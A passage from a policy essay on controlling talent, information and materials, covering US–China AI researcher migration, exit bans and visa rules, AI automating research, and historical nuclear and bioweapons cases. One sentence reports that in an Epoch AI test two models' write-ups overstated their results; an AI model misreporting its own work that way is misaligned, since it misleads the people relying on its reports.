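Stricter controls on ASML's engineers might have delayed the prototype, but refusing to hire Chinese-born engineers would have harmed ASML. Those whom China recruited had spent years improving ASML's machines, and the company would have lost that work. A long ban on working for competitors after retirement would have harmed ASML less, but Dutch courts would have struggled to enforce it in Shenzhen.

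Making the mirrors also requires tacit knowledge, which is held by people at Zeiss. ASML's engineers know what a mirror has to do and how to install it, but ASML buys its mirrors and has never had to make one. China could try to recruit from Zeiss as well, but it would still need the equipment to polish and measure the mirrors.

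## AI researchers between the United States and China

China cannot yet make the mirrors for an advanced lithography machine, but it trains more leading AI researchers than any other country. Many of them work in the United States, where companies depend on them. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, named 11 researchers who were joining a new laboratory to build AI more powerful than the human brain. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Beijing has made it harder for such researchers to leave China, and Washington has made it harder for them to enter the United States.

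### China's controls on leaving

The Chinese government began with informal controls. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces them to the AI company DeepSeek, whose staff began handing in their passports soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as DeepSeek and the internet group Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that Beijing had long held the passports of academics and state employees, but that the focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new.

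Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". It said that the controls covered founders, researchers and executives, but did not explain how the authorities decided who needed approval. In September, again citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. The two reports are consistent, but both come from one news agency.

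The case of Manus, an AI company founded in China but based in Singapore, is better documented. Meta bought the company for $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The government also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

China has also passed a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13 forbids investors to take technology abroad if Chinese law bans its export, or without a licence if its export is restricted. The regulation does not stop engineers from travelling, but Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that investors may not get round Article 13 by relocating technical staff, giving guidance across the border or arranging training overseas. Some companies had treated these methods as a legal grey area. The founder of a start-up can count as an investor,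 and the government can order investors to undo a completed deal.

The exit bans that China introduced on 15 September 2026 cover citizens who violate rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026). Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after returning. A Taiwanese official quoted in The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) said that the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis. China's internet regulator responded to such worries by saying that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

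The written rules therefore allow researchers who have done nothing wrong to travel. Only the informal approvals restrict them, and the evidence for those approvals comes mostly from anonymous sources.

Exit controls may also drive some people away. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. Yugoslavia lost the physicist Bogdan Povh after his director refused to let him attend foreign conferences. Chinese researchers at American companies have a new reason not to go home, since they might not be able to leave again.

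China is also trying to recruit from abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) mentions a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. Chinese universities offer overseas researchers packages that can exceed $400,000, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and a programme called Qiming places people with doctorates and foreign experience in Chinese technology companies. Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

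### America's controls on entering

The main American restriction on Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. Eligibility depends mainly on where applicants have studied or worked, but the proclamation does not name the institutions, so applicants may not know whether it covers them. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it by September 2020, and President Biden left it in force.

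American policy since then has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then in the country. His administration also tried to limit how long foreign students could stay, but The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that a judge had blocked the limits. RIETI's *China in Transition*, a series from a Japanese economic research institute, describes shorter visas and more refusals for Chinese researchers in science and engineering.

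In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B work visas. Official guidance the next month exempted people already in the country who were changing from another visa. A company therefore did not have to pay the fee to hire a Chinese student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, but did have to pay it for one who had just finished at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. The fee was set to last 12 months, but the president could extend it, which made it hard for employers to plan.

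### How many stay and how many return

The best evidence on whether Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States comes from tracking the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at US institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

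With a sample of only 100 people, the true share who stayed could easily be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. The few who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

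In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, the developer of a leading Chinese model. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the researchers who had been based in more than one country, 70.3 percent were now in China.

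The 70.3 percent figure doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers return from abroad, because all the authors had contributed to a Chinese company's work and people who stayed in the United States had little chance of being counted. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to America, 100 come back, and DeepSeek hires only people living in China. All its American-trained staff would be returnees, even though only one in ten researchers came home.

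The career histories are also unreliable. Zegart and Johnston (2025) took them from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research papers, for their first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. That study listed some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka, which suggests that the catalogue had merged people who shared a name. A merged record combines several people's affiliations and citations, so the author appears to have worked in more places and to be more accomplished. This casts doubt on the update's finding that the 80 authors with American ties were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations.

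Correcting such mistakes would probably raise the share of authors who had never left China. But the catalogue can also omit foreign training, because someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing there would appear never to have left, so the share is best treated as roughly half. American training was also usually brief. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had them for only one year.

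Researchers at Stanford used the publications of 1.2 million scholars from 2003 to 2022 to count ethnically Chinese scientists, in all fields, whose affiliation moved from overseas to China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that the yearly number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The count includes moves from Europe and elsewhere in Asia. It also rises when more Chinese scientists are working abroad, even if each is no more likely to return.

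Many people can return even when the rate of return is low. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten of 100 people moved to China over six years, or about 1.7 percent a year. At that rate, 1,409 people would return each year from a group of about 80,000.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In October 2026, newspapers reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person had gone the other way. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that one researcher had made "the reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that 30 people move to the United States each year for every one who moves to China.

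The ratio comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who analysed more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. They assigned researchers to the country where they took their first degree. Their explanation of the 2022 figure shows that they divided the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States by the number of American-origin researchers working in China, so the ratio does not count yearly moves.

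The ratio therefore leaves out Chinese-origin researchers who went home. Yang Zhilin took his first degree in Beijing and works there, so he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, and neither figure in the 30-to-1 ratio would include him. He is still one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, and the Stanford definition would make him a returnee. If a thousand more people like him returned from America, the ratio would fall only because fewer of them would remain in the United States. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then went home, however, would count as an American-origin researcher in China.

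The ratio also depends on a very small number of American-origin researchers in China. Chinese-origin researchers working anywhere outside China made up about 18 percent of the sample, or around 1,800 people. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 American-origin researchers in China. The 2022 study used a much smaller sample, so its ratio of 46 to 1 probably depended on only a few such researchers, and the fall to 30 may be partly due to chance.

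| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| All authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |

The study's net figures are easy to misread in the same way. It reports that the United States gained 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China lost 1,729, but the US gain seems to have built up over many years. In the sample of just over 10,000 researchers, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent had taken their first degree there, a difference of about 2,100 people.

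The table helps explain why the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in America rose by 4 percentage points even though more Chinese-origin researchers are staying in China. Chinese-origin researchers working outside China fell only slightly as a share of all authors, from about 20 percent (46 × 0.43) to 18 percent (57 × 0.31), while the American share of all authors fell much more.

NeurIPS is an imperfect guide to who builds the most advanced models, because companies keep much of that work secret. The leading institution in the study was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Part of that change may have happened because American companies publish less. If so, the table understates how many top researchers work in the United States.

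The figures also reflect decisions people made years ago, so the American restrictions of 2025 would barely show yet. Arrivals can fall sharply long before the number of researchers in the country does. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, but it does not explain how this was measured.

### What the restrictions did to research

These counts do not show how much of the change is due to American policy, because China's AI industry was improving at the same time. To separate the two effects, economists have compared researchers affected by the tensions with similar researchers who were less affected.

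*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to scientists' CVs and publications. It found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries, so China did not gain all the talent that America lost. These changes came before Proclamation 10043, so they suggest that a hostile atmosphere can deter people without a formal ban.

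The atmosphere worsened after November 2018, when the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. The department investigated many academics of Chinese descent, and several of the cases collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

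In the same period, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists over undisclosed foreign ties. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 113,000 American scientists. After the investigations began, those with past collaborators in China became less productive than those with past collaborators in other countries. Flynn and colleagues estimate that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in America by 2 to 6 percent.

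Some research in China suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin, Paluskiewicz and colleagues, 2023) found that the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The effect was larger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. Flynn and colleagues found no fall in the average number of papers by researchers in China. The two results are compatible because Flynn and colleagues measured the quantity of papers by all researchers in China, not the quality of work by a well-connected minority.

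Limits on work visas can also send jobs abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2024) found that American multinationals that could not get enough H-1B visas hired more people at their foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China. A company that opens a laboratory in Beijing because it cannot bring an engineer to Seattle helps train China's workforce.

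None of these studies is specifically about AI, and publications are a poor measure of progress on a commercial model. The studies do show that the restrictions harmed the United States, but evidence that the restrictions slowed Chinese AI is harder to find.

### Restrict or attract

The case for restricting access is that American laboratories are training people who go on to build a rival's technology. Yang is one example. Another is Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI who moved to the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that returning researchers carry tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Deemed export rules do little about this because they apply to particular controlled technologies.

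A broad ban would be a poor way to stop this because, as with Iranian students, it would also keep in China the researchers who would have stayed abroad. If ten of every 100 Chinese researchers return, a ban would hurt China only if American training made each returnee more than ten times as useful. Yang may be that exceptional, but nobody could have identified him when he applied to Carnegie Mellon.

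Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that the 100 researchers in the sample had settled in America by 2019 and that newer arrivals may be more likely to leave. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him go back to China. If that were typical, China would gain if training made each returnee only a little more than three times as useful. The return rate among recent graduates is therefore the most important missing number. A government worried about particular military institutes could also screen only for ties to them, as Proclamation 10043 tries to do, though its vagueness deters other people too.

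Sheehan and Zhuang want the United States to attract and keep as many top researchers as it can by offering research grants, predictable visas and a country where foreigners want to live. They also want better schools for Americans. Deliberately drawing away a rival's best people is often called a brain-drain strategy.

If the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China had stayed at 57 percent instead of rising to 69, about 12 percent of Chinese-origin authors would now be working somewhere else. Because Chinese-origin researchers make up 57 percent of all authors, that is about 7 percent of the total. If they had all gone to the United States, it would have about 41 percent of authors and China 34 percent, roughly the reverse of their current shares.

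But a brain drain on that scale would have left China with a third of the authors. DeepSeek built its models with a few hundred people, and only 31 of them worked on all seven papers. The United States would have to attract nearly all of China's AI researchers before China could no longer staff a company of that size. Recruitment is a good way to strengthen American AI but a poor way to stop Chinese AI. China's travel approvals now make recruitment even harder, because the people American companies most want to hire may not be able to leave.

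In March 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued for treating the contest as one between systems. On this view, researchers go where they find good universities, reliable funding and interesting work, so a government should improve those conditions before it worries about who crosses the border. Johnston and Zegart argue similarly in their Hoover Institution update, calling the advantage of American research institutions "something to be earned rather than assumed".

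This fits the evidence that about half of DeepSeek's authors never left China, since no American visa decision would have affected them. However, it does not help a consular officer decide on an applicant from a Chinese military university. Building better universities also takes decades, while a government can change its visa rules in a week. Immigration is also part of the American system, since about two-thirds of NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere.

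### When AI does more of the research

All these policies assume that skilled people will remain scarce, but AI systems now do part of their work. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, when the answers were easy to check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or outperformed skilled people.

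The models have done worse at inventing new methods. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two of them to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

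If AI models can write code and run experiments but still need people to choose the ideas and check the results, losing a few of the best researchers could do more damage than before. Suppose a project requires 20 weeks of devising methods and 80 weeks of coding and testing. If its best people leave and devising methods takes twice as long, the project takes 120 weeks instead of 100, or 20 percent longer. If AI cuts the coding and testing to eight weeks, the same departures lengthen the project from 28 weeks to 48, or by 71 percent. Losing ordinary programmers would matter much less.

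This would change once models could also devise the methods. At the rate METR measured, that might happen soon, though a trend in tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to original research. A country short of researchers could then run more copies of a good model instead, if it had the compute. Visas and exit bans would have little effect on the supply of research, and governments would care more about who can use the models.

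Beijing can stop Moonshot's engineers from travelling abroad, but it cannot recall the models they have already released. Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers a user needs to run a model) of several of their models, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on them.

American developers can refuse to serve Chinese customers, but that is hard to enforce. According to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report, China's internet regulator was investigating in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests on to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. If they had, they were using an American model without hiring anyone who had worked on it. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own staff, but it would lose the income from selling access.

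A company whose models could do AI research would have to worry more about its staff. An engineer who leaves today takes only what he knows, but one who left with a copy of the weights could give his new employer as many artificial researchers as it had chips to run. Screening staff by nationality would be a crude defence, since it would exclude many of the people who build the models. Limiting who can copy the weights would protect against employees from any country.

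## People, materials and information compared across the cases

States have usually been able to control information or equipment instead of people. For example, a rule on who may copy an AI model's weights controls information, and a limit on chip sales controls equipment. In the table, the country in brackets is the rival that lost people or that another state wanted to hold back.

| Case (rival) | Lever | What the rival lost | What it still lacked | Estimated delay | Who gained |
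|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals from 1933 (Germany) | Dismissal | 15% of university physicists, with 64% of the citations | A decision to build, a feasibility study, heavy water, factories | None, as it never started a bomb programme | Britain and the United States |
| Refugees in the Allied programmes (Germany) | Admission | Frisch, Peierls, Bethe and others | As above | None for Germany; the memorandum may have saved the Americans about five months | Britain and the United States, and the Soviet Union through Fuchs |
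| German specialists after 1945 (Soviet Union) | Recruitment, exit permits | Von Braun and other leading rocket engineers | Uranium and practice in making the metal, both of which it found in Germany | None shown; Riehl's group saved it 6 to 12 months in making uranium metal | Both sides |
| Qian Xuesen (China) | Exit ban, then deportation | Five years of his work | A missile to copy, factories | Probably little; never getting him back might have cost a year or two | China |
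| Former Soviet scientists (Iran, North Korea and others) | Grants, exit controls | Possible recruits | Varied; often industry and components | No estimate | Russia, which kept its specialists |
| Foreign training (Pakistan, Yugoslavia) | Open access, few controls | Pakistan: little; Yugoslavia: most of its senior nuclear scientists | Pakistan: parts, which it bought; Yugoslavia: good management | Barring Khan might have cost Pakistan two years or more | Pakistan, Khan's customers, Western laboratories |
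| Study bans and killings (Iran) | Refusal of training, killing | Some university places; five specialists in 2010–2020 and, by Israel's count, at least 14 in 2025 | Possibly a decision to build; access to its uranium is uncertain | Bans: no estimate; killings: "years", says an Israeli ambassador | No state gained talent |
| Chip engineers (China) | Limits on US persons, trade-secret laws | Some American staff | EUV machines, mirrors, strong light sources | No estimate for the controls on people | China, which hired Liang and ASML veterans |
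| AI researchers (China) | Job offers, partly offset by visa limits | 87 of 100 leading researchers who were in America in 2019 stayed | The most advanced chips | No estimate | Mainly the United States |

In almost every case the rival lacked something besides people, usually something that took longer to supply than people did. The cases differ most in how easily the rival could replace what it had lost. The estimates of delay are rough, and those for Qian and Khan are little better than guesses.

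### The same tests for all three

A government deciding what to control can ask the same five questions about people, information and materials.

| | People | Information | Materials and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Partly, from travel and publications | Rarely, and a copy leaves no gap | Often, because the plants are large |
| Can they count it? | They can count heads but not skill | No | Yes, if inspectors can get in |
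| Can they withhold it? | Only within the limits of law and borders | Until someone publishes or steals it | Yes, where there are few suppliers |
| Can the rival replace it? | By training, usually over years | By rediscovery, sometimes within weeks | By building an industry, sometimes over decades |
| Does it move by its own choice? | Yes | No | No |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies similar tests to the inputs of AI. It rates talent low for how easily a government can quantify it, and medium for how easily a government can detect it or deny others access to it. Counting citations doesn't solve the problem of quantifying talent, because citations favour older researchers and vary between fields. Civil liberties also rightly limit what a government may do to people. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements,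 but the earlier cases support them. American officials had lists of the German scientists they wanted to keep from the Soviet Union but could not stop them walking into another zone.

People choose where to go and how hard to work, so a state can win them over with a job offer, unlike a rival's uranium. It can also lose them to a rival's offer. Even those who stay can refuse to help. Soviet officials could use every barrel of the uranium they found in Germany, but two of their German scientists at Obninsk went on strike. Sastry and colleagues give a recent example from AI, in which protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract.

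### How much skill stays with people

MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge is the best argument for controlling people, since a rival who steals the documents does not get the skill. It also implies that a country could lose the skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers in 1995, and that the number was falling. If those designers died without training successors, the country would have to repeat something like the original invention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament permanent.

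Their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, from interviews with weapons designers, and from countries that tried to copy a bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, describes the first plan for Los Alamos. In 1942 the physicist John Manley allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical jobs that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard.

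The designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer programs could not replace judgement, and that production workers had to learn how to fill gaps in the written specifications. MacKenzie admits that this testimony should be partly discounted. American laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and it helped their case to claim that only experience and testing could keep the weapons reliable. The designers also worked on compact, highly refined weapons. Older, heavier types tolerate more error, and a state building its first bomb would probably choose one of those.

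The attempts at copying are more useful evidence. The Soviet team had Fuchs's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people. A colleague wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work".

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, which should have made copying easier for Britain. But they often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. A 1944 plan assumed that fewer than 400 staff could handle all of Britain's atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

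MacKenzie also points out that both copies took longer than the original. By his dates, the Americans needed three years, the Soviets four and the British five. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the figures include the time spent making plutonium, which probably determined when the Soviet bomb was ready. France also took five years, without close contact with an earlier team. If personal contact saved Britain time, its programme lost that time to shortages elsewhere.

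Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is the best evidence against a strong version of the argument. The most embarrassing early failures happened at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two devices fizzled in 1953 although its staff could read Los Alamos's documents. But Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so its failures don't show that the documents were inadequate. The record suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a newcomer and makes its programme larger, but has not stopped a state that had the material and persisted.

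### Why expertise transfers badly

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached similar conclusions about biological weapons, partly by interviewing people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book, summarises how she thinks laboratories lose knowledge. A written protocol leaves out much of what its author does, so a researcher usually has to travel with it and demonstrate the method. The new laboratory then adapts the method and seldom records the changes. People also solve fewer problems when they fear their managers or are not allowed to talk to one another.

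Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secret programmes suffer most from these problems because they have to restrict who may share what. She found the same obstacles in small programmes, such as those of South Africa and the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, as in large ones. A ban that drives a programme underground may therefore slow it in a way that counting lost scientists would not show.

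Her work also suggests that one person takes less to a new employer than their skills would imply. She draws on research by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who argue that much of an organisation's knowledge lies in how its people, tasks and tools fit together. Yugoslavia's bomb programme never got these to fit together. Liang Mong-song had five former TSMC colleagues with him at Samsung, which may have mattered almost as much as his own experience.

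Still, a badly run programme can produce a great deal. Central planning, shortages and secrecy led some people in the Soviet biological programme to fake results, yet the programme made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a defector's account that Eden cites. Eden also asks whether the argument will hold now that newer tools have made genes much easier to edit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book leaves that question open. Dennis's example of the polymerase chain reaction raised the same question about skill that manufacturers build into a machine.

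### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next state to get the bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory tested how far such a state could get without secret information. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from open sources. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

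According to the National Security Archive, which published newly declassified papers on the experiment in January 2025, the physicists had to avoid classified information but could get unclassified help, including computing. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody would give them hints through facial expressions.

Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. The team finished its draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Pipkorn had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. James Frank, an experienced designer at Livermore, told Dobson and Selden that the finished device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

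Two Livermore critics were less sure. According to the Nuclear Museum, they reported that the laboratory's calculations, which used programs the team did not have, disagreed with the team's. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test practical skills. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and plutonium. A typical estimate put the plutonium plants at $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them, including pay for several hundred people. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), an essay on a blog about nuclear secrecy, also argues that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with making the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without dying.

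The team was not typical of newly qualified physicists either. Frank placed all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. They also knew that a bomb could work. Their report discusses possible security leaks at the laboratory, so they may have learned a little more than an outsider could.

The experiment therefore weakens the case for keeping bomb designs secret more than it weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Frank thought that blueprints were easier to pass on than understanding. But the length of the experiment matters for talent denial, because beginners finished a credible design in under three years, while the first Soviet, British and French bombs took four or five years in all. A country that lost its experienced designers at the outset might still have had a design from beginners before its plutonium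 was ready. It would then have had to make and assemble the parts, which is where experience probably matters most.

### The papers physicists held back

Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research from Germany years before any government did. He had transferred his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British navy to keep it secret. In early 1939 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish on the subject, but he could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, and that one refusal was enough to defeat the effort. The group's papers appeared in *Nature* in March and April, and Ord reports that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second.

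Szilard had more success in America in 1940. Fermi withheld his results on graphite as a moderator, and the physicist Louis Turner withheld a paper proposing that a bomb could use plutonium, which nobody had yet made. American scientists then began systematically withholding important atomic results.

Despite efforts at secrecy, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, which forms when uranium absorbs a neutron, in June 1940. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had already thought of using element 93 in a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, the American paper corrected him by showing that the element soon decays into element 94, plutonium, which lasts far longer. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then work out that plutonium might explode. The Americans withheld their next paper, on plutonium, from January 1941 until 1946.

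Ord, by contrast, thinks no country that needed the 1940 paper noticed it at the time, and he dates Germany's own idea of a plutonium bomb to July 1940. Popp and colleagues are more convincing on Germany, because they name a reader and say what he learned, and July was only a month after the paper appeared. Ord's point does fit the Soviet Union, where physicists took in the paper only in 1943, after their spies had alerted them to plutonium.

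The leak did not bring Germany closer to a bomb, because Germany had no cyclotron in which to make samples and no order to proceed. Withholding the graphite results may not have mattered much either. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans, who had given up on graphite, apparently missed it. Information helps a rival only if someone there realises what it is good for, so using it also takes people.

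Secrecy can also draw attention to what it protects. Soviet scientists inferred that America was working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the American government published an official report on the project, then removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the missing sentence. Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret by showing every government that money spent on developing a bomb would not be wasted.

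### Science cut off from foreign journals

The First World War provides better numbers on what happens when scientists lose access to each other's work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the delay from the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Allied scientists also barred scientists from Germany and its wartime allies from most international conferences, a boycott that officially ended in 1926.

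Scientists soon cited far less recent work by the other side, whose share of citations fell by about 85 percent relative to work from their own side. They more likely hadn't seen the new papers than refused to credit an enemy, because citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way.

To find out whether this harmed their research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the other side's best work with scientists whose fields had relied on work from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. The general pattern held when the study left out chemists, who had done the most weapons work.

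Most of the harm came from losing a small amount of excellent research. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1 percent of foreign papers suffered at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. In absolute terms, the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the less productive half.

These results are a warning to states that want to cut off a rival, because the American biochemists were on the side that organised the boycott. The results reflect lost chances to talk as well as unread papers, since there were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. A government today could not delay a published paper by 500 days, because anyone can download it. A company can keep its best work back for longer by never publishing it, but only until its staff leave or someone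 steals it.

### Why fissile material is the firmer barrier

A country needs a minimum quantity of enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. Unlike information, these materials cannot be copied, so a supplier who hands some over has less left. Making them requires plants that others can often detect, and their radioactivity helps inspectors identify them and customs officers find them at borders.

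Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. Ord calculates that Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the spending, while Los Alamos and other research took about 8 percent. He warns that these shares understate the importance of scientists, who were cheap to employ but very hard to find. Even after finding them, though, a rival would still have had to build large production plants.

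The International Atomic Energy Agency and national authorities also track fissile material from the mine onwards, using records, serial numbers, cameras and inspections. Sastry and colleagues think this system deserves some of the credit for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. Alliances and politics must deserve some too, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the tracking system.

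Controls on material are effective only at certain points. The attempt to buy up the world's uranium ore failed because ore is too common. Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that a few dozen people can now do the enrichment that once took an industrial city. Material accounts also stop being useful when a government shuts out inspectors, as Iran has done at its bombed sites. Material and people are not fully separate barriers, because somebody has to know how to run the plant. Riehl's 14 specialists mattered to Stalin's bomb because they worked on the material.

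### Whether compute is the counterpart for AI

Sastry and colleagues propose that controls on compute can do for AI some of what controls on fissile material do for nuclear weapons. They rate compute high on all four of their tests. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, and anyone with access can count the chips. The supply chain is also very concentrated. By their count, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

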